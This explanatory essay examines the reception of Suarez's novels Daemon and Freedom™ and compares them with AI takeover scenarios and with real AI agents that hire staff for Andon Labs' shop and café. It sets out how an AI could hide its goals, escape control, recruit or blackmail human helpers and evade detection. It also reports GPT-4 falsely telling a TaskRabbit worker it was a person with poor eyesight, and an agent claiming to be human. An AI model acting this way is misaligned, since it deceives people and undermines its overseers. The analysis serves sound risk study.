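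Rick Howard, the security chief of Palo Alto Networks, wrote the company's review. He posted the same review on his own blog as *Book Review: Daemon (2006) and Freedom™ (2010)*. He wrote an earlier version while working at iDefense, a firm that sells intelligence about computer threats, and that job may explain why he was so interested in the games.

Howard thought that good players learn to lead teams, but he also saw how useful a game could be to an enemy. Players can log in from anywhere under invented names and talk by voice or text. Because they regularly discuss how to attack buildings in the game, a real plot would sound like ordinary game talk. American intelligence agencies had already considered this. Howard cites an article about it from March 2007, when hardly anyone had read *Daemon*, so Suarez and the agencies seem to have had the same worry independently.

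Other security endorsements survive as single lines on Daniel Suarez's website, under *More praise for Daemon*. Donald Donzal, editor in chief of *The Ethical Hacker Network*, a site for people who test defenses by attacking them, called it "no typical hacking story". Jim Rapoza of the trade magazine *eWeek* thought companies might someday have to defend themselves against automated threats much smarter than a virus, and said the ideas in *Daemon* would then move to the nonfiction shelves.

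### Did the novels enter the Cybersecurity Canon?

Howard started the Cybersecurity Canon in 2013. In his review of 18 February 2014, he called Suarez's novels "Cybersecurity Canon-worthy", but he presented them only as early candidates. A committee then had to choose which candidates to induct.

Palo Alto Networks' *Rejoice! Eight New Books Inducted into the Cybersecurity Canon* (2016) gives the results of the Canon's first rounds. Suarez was not selected in 2014 or 2015, and he isn't among the authors named for 2016. The committee chose one book from about twenty candidates in 2014, Parmy Olson's *We Are Anonymous*; four from about thirty in 2015, including *The Cuckoo's Egg*; and eight from 45 in 2016.

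The committee was open to fiction. Mark Russinovich's thriller *Zero Day* won a public vote in 2016, and in 2019 the committee gave lifetime awards to the novelist Neal Stephenson and the security writer Bruce Schneier. According to Palo Alto Networks (2019), each man had so many books on the candidate list that the members couldn't choose between them.

The meaning of "Canon" has changed. In 2016, only the few winning books entered the Canon. When Ohio State University took over the project in 2020, *About Cybersecurity Canon* (Patton, 2020) described two steps, in which the committee admits books to the Canon and gives a few of them a place in its Hall of Fame. *Daemon* and *Freedom™* can safely be described as recommended by the Canon's founder, but nothing in the early lists supports calling them Hall of Fame books.

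### The man from the White House

William O'Brien, the White House's director of cybersecurity and communications policy, called *Daemon* the greatest techno-thriller, "period", and found it arguably more terrifying than the Internet doomsday that experts had long feared.

According to Klau, O'Brien, who had been to the same university, phoned him in the spring of 2008 to ask about working at Google. O'Brien offered Klau's children a tour of the White House, and when Klau called to thank him, Klau mentioned a novel that he thought someone in O'Brien's job should read. O'Brien liked it and wrote the blurb.

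O'Brien knew the subject and may have meant every word, but he was giving his own opinion of a thriller that an acquaintance, Rick Klau, had recommended. No government office had studied the book. Penguin Random House still advertises *Daemon* with a line from Entertainment Weekly calling it "so frightening even the government has taken note", which may refer to O'Brien.

Suarez's website also quotes reviews selectively. Publishers Weekly called the novel a perfect gift "for a favorite computer geek or anyone who appreciates thrills", but the site's version omits the computer geek, presumably to avoid putting off other readers. The site quotes Peters's praise for the first-rate technology and the characters he cared about, but omits his main complaint, that Sobol's recruits are far too effective. Peters argued that we call people misfits because they can't take direction or work toward a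 goal, whatever the reward, so he didn't believe a "cast of hooligans" could redeem society.

### Is the technology accurate?

Most readers who worked with computers found *Daemon* plausible. Fourmilab says that most stories about computers taking over are implausible or laughable because they give computers powers they don't have, and that this novel "gets it right". Kim Kovacs, who works in computing and reviewed the book for BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of Daemon by Daniel Suarez*, was impressed by how well Suarez knew corporate networks.

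Suarez claimed more than that. According to the page for his talk at Microsoft Research, he "declares that all technology depicted in the book is accurate and in current use". Even his admirers claimed less. Peters placed the technology in the very near future, and Howard thought much of it was still some years from general use.

Asadoorian cited the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the Pentagon's research agency, as proof that such cars were real. They were, but they were less capable than the cars in Suarez's novels, which hunt people through ordinary traffic and rarely get stuck. In the 2007 final, six of the eleven cars finished a closed course at a former air base.

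In his first review, Klau called the story far-fetched "but only in the aggregate", because each component was reasonable on its own. Small doubts about each part add up, just as a long plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is reliable. A reviewer can therefore find every break-in sound and still have no reason to believe in the Daemon as a whole.

The reviewers' expertise was mostly in break-ins, and readers can trust their judgment of those. They knew no better than anyone else whether thousands of executives would keep a secret. Some doubted the whole plot, usually because Sobol foresees so much. A review titled *Daemon* on the Serriere blog objected, as Fourmilab did, that the program runs without bugs. It also objected that the program needs no human support.

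Hickerson (2009), in *Review: "Daemon" by Daniel Suarez*, took the plot itself as evidence of how open our networks are to attack, citing how easily the Daemon gets a prisoner released. But Suarez made the prison's computers as weak as his plot needed. Somebody would have to test real ones to learn whether they are that weak.

### What general readers disliked

The most hostile review, *The Stigma of Self-Publishing, Part 1* (2009) on the blog Hotsheet, calls *Daemon* a "half-baked techno-thriller" and says Charles Stross handled its big ideas more completely and plausibly in *Halting State*. The comparison is fair, since people in Stross's 2007 novel who think they are playing a spy game are actually running errands for an intelligence agency. Library Journal liked the action and the dialogue but wanted "a more logical plot".

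Reviewers disagreed about the characters. Peters said Suarez was the first technologist whose novel had made him care about the people in it. M. A. Orthofer, who gave the book a B in *The Complete Review* (2013), found the characters thin but thought this hardly mattered in such extreme situations. Bookreporter advised readers not to get too fond of anyone, since nearly everyone is disposable. Howard found the romance between Ross and Philips a little forced.

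Reviewers disagreed about the computing because they knew different amounts about it. Bookreporter suggested that older readers keep a 16-year-old nearby to interpret. Kovacs thought the explanations were too long for experts and no use to anybody else. Orthofer thought computer enthusiasts would want more of them, and that Suarez was too fond of using driverless cars to get rid of the Daemon's enemies.

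The violence bothered relatively few reviewers. The Escapist, a video game magazine, reported that *Daemon* had far fewer guns than Tom Clancy's books. A reader called Thomcat, writing on *Worlds Without End* (2018), found the book hard to put down but took off a star the second time for "too much villainy", and noted that others had complained of depravity in the middle of the story.

Trade reviewers disagreed about *Freedom™*. Kirkus Reviews had called *Daemon* "a stunner", but its review of the sequel said that "techno thriller surrenders to nerd lit" (Kirkus Reviews, 2009). The reviewer regretted the loss of the first book's sharper line between good and evil, which had given readers who weren't "web-oriented" someone to root for. Publishers Weekly thought the second book surpassed the first. John Walker of Fourmilab admired the moral blurring that bothered Kirkus.

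### Popular, but was it influential?

*Daemon* became a bestseller, Hollywood bought an option on it, and Suarez later spoke at Google, Amazon and NASA's Ames research center. Security professionals recommended it to each other. But nobody seems to have documented a training course, a government policy or a research project that changed because of the novels.

The cases that look most like the books' influence turn out to be resemblances. Howard noticed that the darknet's glasses were eerily like Google Glass, which appeared six years after the book, but he calls this only "a nice prediction to get right". Dozens of people at Google had read *Daemon* by then, but engineers had been building glasses of this kind since long before Suarez wrote about them. The clearest documented borrowing is John Robb's use of the word "darknet" in writing about local economies.

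The novels may have had effects that are hard to trace. A manager who read *Daemon* on holiday might have moved the company's backups somewhere safer without telling anyone why. Asadoorian hoped for this sort of change and may have got some of it. The Canon could spread the novels' influence more visibly, because Ohio State still runs it and promotes it to teachers. In slides for a symposium on cybersecurity education, Armstrong (2025) invited teachers to build toolkits for using the Canon's books in their courses. Suarez's novels would reach a classroom this way only if a teacher chose them from the Canon's long list.

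Security and AI specialists don't appear to have published any substantial reassessment of the novels since 2023, which is surprising given how much software has changed. The recent readings come from outside those fields. The 2025 article in *Humanities* that quotes Sobol on parasites is literary scholarship. Warwick, a general book reviewer, put *Daemon* among the best books of 2023 on his site, fourteen years after Dutton published it, and called it a novel about "homicidal narrow AI".

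## Which AI risk scenarios have software gaining resources through people?

While security professionals were recommending *Daemon* to each other, a small number of writers on AI were asking how a machine without a body could take over the world. Most of them had the machine start as Suarez's does, by getting people to do the physical work. The main difference is that Suarez's software always depends on those people, while in most of these scenarios the machine eventually stops needing them.

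### One helper for one week

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined the shortest stage in which software works through people. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, he answers people who think a very fast mind would be no great threat because it could act only at the speed of human hands. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

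Yudkowsky replies that such a mind would use slow hands to build faster ones. If it thought a million times as fast as a person, it would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and a week would give it more than 19,000 years to plan. He compares its situation to that of a human civilization locked in a box, able to reach the outside world only through mechanical arms that barely move. People there would put all their effort into getting better arms.

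In his example, the AI learns to design proteins and orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories. It then finds at least one person online "who can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into receiving the deliveries and combining them. The mixture forms very simple molecular machines, which build better ones. After about a week, the AI can make things itself and no longer needs people.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain where the AI gets the money for the laboratory bills. The helper may not know whom he is working for, since a good cover story would be enough to get his help. From then on the AI "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". These are roughly the methods the Daemon uses.

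He also explains that novelists would choose a weaker machine because a good story needs an opponent that is frightening but can't crush the heroes at once. The Daemon needs thousands of helpers, which gives Sebeck and Philips people to chase, whereas they would have nothing to do if the story were over in a week.

Nobody has built molecular machines like the ones this plan requires. Yudkowsky admits he made up the pathway, and he warns that adding details to a prediction often makes it sound more convincing but makes it less likely to come true.

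His defense is that the AI would switch to another route if one was blocked. But the routes, like the copies of the Daemon's code, might share a weakness, such as needing a way to build machines extremely fast. If that turned out to be impossible, the AI would depend on people for physical work for much longer.

### Pretending to be nice

Bostrom's own book, *Superintelligence* (2014), retells the laboratory scenario and puts it into a more general account of how an AI might take over. A reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers" that would help:

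- improving its own intelligence;
- strategy, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for escaping control and getting support;
- hacking, for stealing money and computers;
- research, for inventing weapons and other technology;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

For Bostrom, an AI has one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better at the relevant skill than everyone else in the world combined, so being as persuasive as the best salesman alive wouldn't count. The Daemon has none of these superpowers. It is good at hacking but needs Gragg's help, and it persuades people mainly by finding those with little to lose.

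The guide's summary divides the takeover into four stages. First, researchers build an AI that can help improve itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and becomes far more intelligent than people. Third, according to *Superintelligence 8*, it makes a long-term plan and "pretends to be nice", escaping from human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly. By then it may be so capable that it has no reason to hide, according to a blog summary of *Superintelligence* (2020).

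Bostrom's AI can deceive helpers who know it is an AI. A programmer might give it more computing power, for example, in the mistaken belief that it shares his goals. This would be harder to guard against than a stranger's cover story, because the programmer could check who had asked him for help and still be wrong about why. Mosely is in a similar position in *Daemon*, since he knows that a machine is giving him orders but not what Sobol ultimately wants.

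### A machine with human owners

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which people stay in charge. A group called the Omega Team secretly builds an AI named Prometheus and keeps it cut off from the Internet. The team first puts it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay people small amounts for short tasks. Prometheus earns about a million dollars a day before the team worries about being noticed.

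Sobol's program pays people to do things software can't. Prometheus earns its first money by doing people's jobs, and its customers pay without knowing who did the work.

The team spends this money on computing power, uses it to make popular films, and then sets up companies to turn Prometheus's designs into products. The employees don't know where the designs come from. Many of them have good jobs, and none are blackmailed. The team later uses news channels and political movements to gain control of the world.

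The Omegas are closer to a living Sobol than to the Daemon, because they set the goals and can change their minds. Their program is much cleverer than Sobol's but much less independent. Tegmark later considers how the program might escape. In one version, it wins over a widowed team member by imitating his late wife. Like Yudkowsky's AI, it needs only one helper, and it finds him by looking for someone lonely.

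### Hundreds of millions of office workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that an AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He imagined a company building a system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could reuse the training computers to run a great many copies.

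Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second. This gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years of work. The company could therefore run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million of them, so his argument doesn't depend on getting the figure exactly right.

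These copies make money by trading in financial markets and inventing things. At first the money belongs to the companies that run them, so the copies would have to divert some of it. If 300 million copies each earned $1 a day after costs, and they diverted one dollar in a thousand, they would have about $110 million after a year, more than the tens of millions Sobol started with.

The AIs also need somewhere to keep their computers safe from anyone who wants to switch them off. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters" and suggests that human allies could rent or buy it. The AIs might win these allies by manipulation, deception, threats or honest promises, including a promise to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. They could also give allies inventions and instructions for getting rich. The property would be in people's names, so the authorities would have little reason to look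 inside.

Some of these helpers know whom they are working for. Karnofsky also imagines people who, like the contractor who raised the cable in *Daemon*, help unknowingly, in their case by helping to build robots that the AIs can later take over. He thinks threats might work on political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs, much as Sobol's video works on executives.

Karnofsky gives two versions of the story. In one, companies already use AI everywhere, and the AI copies mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together. In the other, people have been cautious and run only a few AIs, but one of them breaks into enough computers to copy itself and then finds a few people to rent more computers for it. To an outsider, this might look like normal business, with some traders renting servers.

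The weakest part of the argument is the premise that all these copies want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. Karnofsky acknowledges assuming that this happens "for some weird reason" and leaves the explanation for later posts. He therefore concludes only that such AIs could defeat everyone if they wanted to.

### A machine that isn't ready to do without people

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes a story about Sable, an AI that secretly escapes from the company that trained it. Sable gets money online, some of it by theft, and uses people for work it can't do itself. Only some of them know they are dealing with an AI.

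Sable still depends on people to run power stations and computer factories, a problem that the AI in the 2008 chapter solved in a week. Killing everyone at once would end Sable's plans, so it releases a disease that leaves the economy short of workers and makes people desperate for an AI's help in finding treatments. They hand over more computers and build more robots, until Sable can manage without people.

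Sable resembles the Daemon much more than Yudkowsky's earlier AI did. Both need a working economy, hide inside it, and get people to strengthen them for reasons of their own. But the people who strengthen Sable are building their replacements, while Greeley's machinists keep a place in the Daemon's economy.

### How the scenarios compare with the Daemon

| | Source of the goals | Intelligence | Income | How it gets people to help | Dependence on people |
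|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Daemon | Sobol, later also its members | Follows rules without understanding them | Sobol's money, then a levy on companies | Pay, status, threats, a cause | Permanent |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Whatever its makers built in, perhaps by mistake | Far above human, and very fast | Not explained | Pay, blackmail or a cover story | About a week |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The AI's own goals, which it hides | Far above human | Work and hacking | Social manipulation | Until it can act openly |
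| Tegmark's Prometheus, 2017 | The Omega Team | Far above human | Piecework, films, products | Ordinary jobs, media, politics | Its owners stay in charge |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Assumed to be hostile | About human, in huge numbers | Trading and inventions | Deception, threats, promises, money | Until it has enough robots and weapons |
| Sable, 2025 | Its own, as a side effect of training | Above human, and growing | Online, partly by theft | Pay and manipulation | Until robots can run industry |

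The Daemon is by far the least intelligent machine in the table, so it will always need people. Its operatives handle problems that Sobol's scripts don't cover, such as a neighbor who asks questions or a part that doesn't fit. A superintelligent AI could solve these problems itself, so it would need people only for physical work, which robots can take over. Robots running Sobol's scripts would still need help with unexpected problems.

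Another difference is that Sobol chose the Daemon's goals deliberately, and an investigator with the full program could read them. In the scenarios of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares, the makers accidentally build a machine whose goals differ from what they wanted. Arresting the designer would not help in either case, but people can at least learn from Sobol's recordings what they are facing.

### Did these writers get the idea from Suarez?

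*Daemon* almost certainly didn't influence the oldest scenario, which is Yudkowsky's. He had written his chapter by the summer of 2006, since a footnote mentions a journal issue from that summer as having appeared afterward, and *Daemon* didn't go on sale until December. He was still updating the text in 2007, so he could have read the novel and added the paid helper, but hardly anyone had heard of the book by then. Suarez can't have borrowed from the chapter either, since he had finished his manuscript by early 2004.

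The later scenarios have their own clear sources. Bostrom's book retells Yudkowsky's example. Karnofsky points readers to Bostrom's chapter and also credits the blog *Wait But Why*, the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, and a discussion with Carl Shulman. He uses the *Terminator* films as a familiar story for comparison.

William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) is a closer fictional parallel. Its software improves people's emails so that they are more likely to get what they ask for. When a programmer tells it to help its own project survive, it begins sending and altering messages to do so. Employees and contractors do what the messages request because the messages seem to come from colleagues. These requests resemble the Daemon's work orders, but the similarity doesn't prove that Hertling took the plot from Suarez.

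Several people thought of this independently, which isn't surprising, since paying somebody is an obvious way for a program to get something done in the physical world.

### When would the machines stop needing people?

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects the change to come quickly. In an interview with Rodriguez, he describes superintelligent systems that are held back because they can't act physically, so they invest heavily in robotics. They convert car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories to make weapons in wartime, and create a robot economy within months.

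He suggests that, as an intermediate step, AI might coach unskilled workers through each task. Mosely's glasses do something similar, as does the voice that tells people in *Daemon* where to carry a part. Workers coached in a converted car factory, however, would be assembling the robots meant to replace them.

A machine that thinks fast would have a strong reason to hurry. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, waiting two days for a parcel would feel like waiting about 55 years. The Daemon doesn't experience delay, so it loses nothing by waiting for months.

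The economist Henry Thompson argues that even a selfish superintelligence might choose to keep people. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he applies old ideas about rulers and bandits to such an AI. Using a simple model, he argues that an AI that wants wealth would stop short of taking everything "under surprisingly weak conditions".

One of these ideas is that a ruler with a stake in the whole economy gains when his subjects do well. Suppose people on a piece of land produce $100 in goods a year. An AI that seizes everything gets $100 once and nothing afterwards, because the people starve. If it takes 30 percent each year instead, it has $120 after four years. The Daemon similarly takes a small share of a company's revenue and leaves the company running.

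Thompson also argues that if people can move, a ruler who takes too much will lose them to another ruler, so several competing AIs might treat people better than one would. Thompson adds that credit can protect the weaker side, because a bandit who has paid in advance for next year's crop needs the farmers alive to grow it.

The argument about rulers works best while people produce more for the AI than anything else would. In the example, the AI gets $30 a year from the people on the land. Suppose robots could produce $40 a year there after costs. They would be far less productive than the people, who produce $100, but the AI could keep all of the $40. It would gain $10 a year by replacing the people, before counting the cost of a fight.

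So people could lose this protection long before robots matched them. If the AI could put its robots on empty land and also keep taxing people, a lower standard would apply, and the AI would have a reason to leave people alone until it ran short of space.

### What if nobody is behind it?

Every machine in the table has a plan, but other writers describe people losing control of an economy without anyone having planned the loss.

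The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an extreme example in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). One automated company makes steel and sells it to another, which makes mining robots and sells them back. The two could keep growing without any human customers. Neither company is trying to take over the world or has to deceive anyone.

Alexander wasn't sure that this could happen in an economy as complicated as the real one. He reasoned that the first companies sold things to people, and later companies sold things to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to a person. A closed loop would have to form by accident, but he worried that one might be enough.

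*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that people lose much of their influence as AI takes over more of their work, even without a closed loop. Companies and governments have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI reduces that need. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, since AI could also produce more of what people read and watch.

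Competition would push firms to let software direct them, as Sobol's threats do in the novels. Suppose two firms each sell a product for $100 that costs $96 to make. One firm lets software make its buying and pricing decisions and cuts its costs to $94. It can charge $98 and still earn $4 on each sale, while its rival has to match the price and earns only $2. The rival's managers may prefer to make their own decisions, but they will find it hard to justify this to their shareholders.

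After the rival copies the change, both firms earn $4 again, while customers pay less and the managers no longer decide very much. Any manager could switch the software off, but that would put their firm in the position the rival was in before it copied the change.

The outcome of this scenario resembles the first half of the Daemon story, because software runs companies that still belong to their shareholders. The process is more like the second half, in which people join the darknet because it is useful to them and no single person directs what it becomes. The scenario is closest to the world Suarez described before Sobol's death, in which businesses were already connected by programs they couldn't do without.

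*Freedom™* differs from Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* on what happens to people afterwards. The Daemon's followers gain influence, for a reason that fits the paper's argument rather well. The darknet needs farmers and machinists, so it has to offer them something in return, including a vote. If robots could have run Greeley, Sobol's program would have had much less reason to give the people there what they wanted.

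This also makes the remedy harder to identify. Sebeck could end the Daemon by answering one question, but no single act could undo thousands of separate decisions to save $2 on a product.

### Could it recruit people without anyone noticing?

According to the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, a listener asked Yudkowsky how an AI could use the atoms in people's bodies for something else without anyone acting for it in the physical world. Even Yudkowsky's disaster story relied on people to make a virus, which the listener called "a pretty huge hole".

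Yudkowsky answered by asking what the listener would do in the machine's place. He imagined a civilization of a billion copies of the famously quick mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and starting with only an Internet connection. At least one of them would very likely find someone willing to do a job for money.

The listener still had a point. A brilliant machine can find helpers more easily, but as long as it needs them, they can refuse, make mistakes or call the police.

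How much this matters depends on the number of people. Suppose each helper has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting something that the police take seriously. The chance that at least one does so is then:

- 1 percent with one helper;
- about 63 percent with 100 helpers;
- more than 99.99 percent with 1,000 helpers.

Yudkowsky's AI could easily keep its secret for a week. An AI that needed a thousand people to run factories and guard buildings almost certainly couldn't, unless those people's reports were too vague to be useful. The police would have little to investigate if a woman told them that her employer communicates only by email and pays on time. If she said that it had asked her to buy a warehouse under her own name and fill it with computers, they might want to inspect the warehouse.

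Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people can go from "not fighting" to "fighting" very quickly once they see a chance to win together. He also imagines that AIs cause trouble in scattered incidents, but the world keeps using AI.

The comparison with revolutions supports the sceptics too. Governments have stopped many plots because one of the plotters talked, and most of those plots are now forgotten. The authorities could also close one suspicious data center without stopping all use of AI, as they might raid one house without emptying the city.

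Karnofsky answers that the AIs could spread across several headquarters and hide some of their copies on other people's computers. An established headquarters might also have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate, as many small countries do. These defenses would help the AIs once they were strong, but not while they were in their first rented building, with few allies and perhaps only one place to hide.

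*analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to turn Karnofsky's argument into a detailed story set in the year he suggests for the first human-level AI. Its author found this difficult, and tentatively thought that the picture of hundreds of millions of AIs doing research and then turning on their employer left out world politics and the messiness of events.

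Rival governments would have good reason to watch each other's largest data centers, so an AI might face spies as well as police. But a government losing a war might knowingly protect an AI that offered it better weapons. Karnofsky suggests a deal of this kind, under which the AI wouldn't have to hide its recruitment from that government.

The Daemon has an easier time than any of these machines because the hoax story discredits witnesses in advance. A real AI would have to discredit witnesses in a similar way, or recruit so few people that nobody put their stories together.

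## Have AI systems hired people and run businesses?

AI agents have so far hired people openly, because the companies that set them up wanted everyone to know. In 2026, agents interviewed and chose the staff of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both businesses have lost money, and people had to sign the leases. A website also opened that year where any agent can pay a person to run an errand.

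A much smaller case came in 2023, when researchers testing GPT-4 had it ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked if it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

### A shop in San Francisco

The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, began with a vending machine in the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agent running the machine lost money, let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

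For the next test, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on a shop in Cow Hollow, a fashionable neighborhood of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told Luna to open a shop there and run it profitably. The budget would cover only about 13 months of rent.

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. The shop stocks candles, prints, games and books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

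Reports disagree about which model Luna runs on, probably because Andon Labs keeps changing it, which would make "Luna" the name of a role that different models fill. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) says Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 in July, and Andon Labs' announcement of a dismissal in August gives Claude Opus 4.8.

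Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, it answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop.

Moneywise reports that Felix Johnson, who got a job there, told USA Today he had been wary because of AI scams. The Daemon approaches Anderson in a way that would justify the same wariness, as a stranger's voice offering work on easy terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while a worker who spoke to Pirate Wires was one of three.

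Andon Labs did much of the work that a landlord, a bank or a court would care about:

| | What Luna did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned the shop and its look | Signed the lease |
| Money | Chose what to buy and what to charge | Supplied the $100,000 and approved large purchases |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and picked people | Employed them formally, with guaranteed pay |
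| Supervision | Gave workers tasks and warnings | Watched Luna and could step in |
| Purpose | Tried to make a profit | Told it to make a profit |

Petersson told USA Today that apart from the lease, Luna "has full autonomy". That is hard to reconcile with the approval of large purchases, which Moneywise also reports. According to News Anyway, a monitoring program constantly compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks a rule. An employee, Leah Stamm, is also Luna's main human contact.

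Other accounts make Luna sound more independent. Sherwood News says Andon Labs handed Luna all responsibilities for running the shop. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says the company gave it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences", although the lease and the employees are legally Andon Labs'. The post isn't strong evidence, because a language model can describe powers it doesn't have, just as the vending machine's agent described a blazer it didn't have. Records of who approved each decision would be better evidence.

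### Five months of losses

Luna's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which cites Time. If the shop keeps losing money at the same rate, the account will be empty in another eight months, nearly two years before the lease ends.

The real loss may be much larger. Five months of rent costs $37,500. Two full-time workers on $20 an hour, close to the city's minimum wage, would cost another $32,000 over the first 20 weeks. Together, these come to $69,500 before Luna buys any stock. Either the shop made about $31,000 on the things it sold, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account.

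If the shop keeps half the price of each item, it would need sales of about $440 a day to make that much. It may have sold that much when it was new, but reporters who visited later found it almost empty. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

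A customer wanted a can of Olipop, a brand of soda. The clerk, Felix, stood in front of him but wasn't allowed to sell it, so the customer had to order through a telephone receiver from Luna, the AI agent. Luna misheard him and said the shop didn't sell lollipops. After they cleared that up, Luna charged him and he tapped his card. The shop still needed a person there, so the agent slowed the sale without saving any labor.

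Felix described the rest of his job in similar terms to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, saying that he almost seemed to be running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna keeps track of deliveries and writes to suppliers. It has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Even so, he called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

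The Daemon also relies on its operatives for this judgment, which Felix sometimes uses to decide which of Luna's orders to ignore. If he did exactly what Luna asked, he would leave the shop unguarded and try to pry a metal cover out of the floor.

### The first dismissal

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to part ways with an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Several news outlets reported this as the first time an AI had fired a person, but the company's account is less dramatic.

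Luna had written an attendance policy soon after the shop opened and then lost track of it. For months Luna warned the worker and arranged extra training but did nothing about the contract. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for any policies it had made, and then to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways". People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

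Andon Labs gave Luna a strong hint by asking about the attendance rules and then asking whether a particular worker was still a good fit. To find out whether Luna would have acted without the hint, the company would have had to keep waiting, which might have been unfair to the other staff.

It did replay the case with seven leading models, and said most would have made the same decision. If the replays included the same hint, they show only that the models agree, as most human managers would, about a worker who is late for almost three shifts in four. A more informative test would give each model several months of ordinary staff records, with no hint, and record when it first raised the problem.

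The company titled its post "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", and another incident supports the first half of that title. In July, an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and recorded "no issue". Luna was running on a different model by then, so the leniency doesn't seem to be specific to one model. Developers train these models to be helpful and pleasant to whoever writes to them, which may make them poor at telling someone off.

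Petersson argues that this should calm fears of ruthless AI bosses, because a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner. The workers' accounts support him. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, supervised by "a damn near non-entity". But a company that has invited reporters to watch has a strong reason to treat its staff well, so the experience of two or three people there is weak evidence of how an agent would behave for an employer who wanted the most work for the least money.

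Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, is more suspicious and sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The shop is certainly good marketing, but a company that only wanted to impress customers would be unlikely to publish that its AI manager forgot its own rules.

Because Andon Labs is the formal employer, workers can take complaints to people at the company. In its launch post, the company promised that, "for now," nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone.

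### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an AI agent called Mona in charge. *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, posted by the user lukaspetersson, quotes the company as saying it signed the lease and then gave the space to Mona. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, set up the utilities, obtained permits and advertised for staff. Fortune says it also read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the job offers. Human baristas make and serve the coffee.

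Mona did the paperwork well but was bad at ordering supplies. In the first week, it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

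Bread was a bigger problem. Some days Mona ordered far too much, and on other days it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

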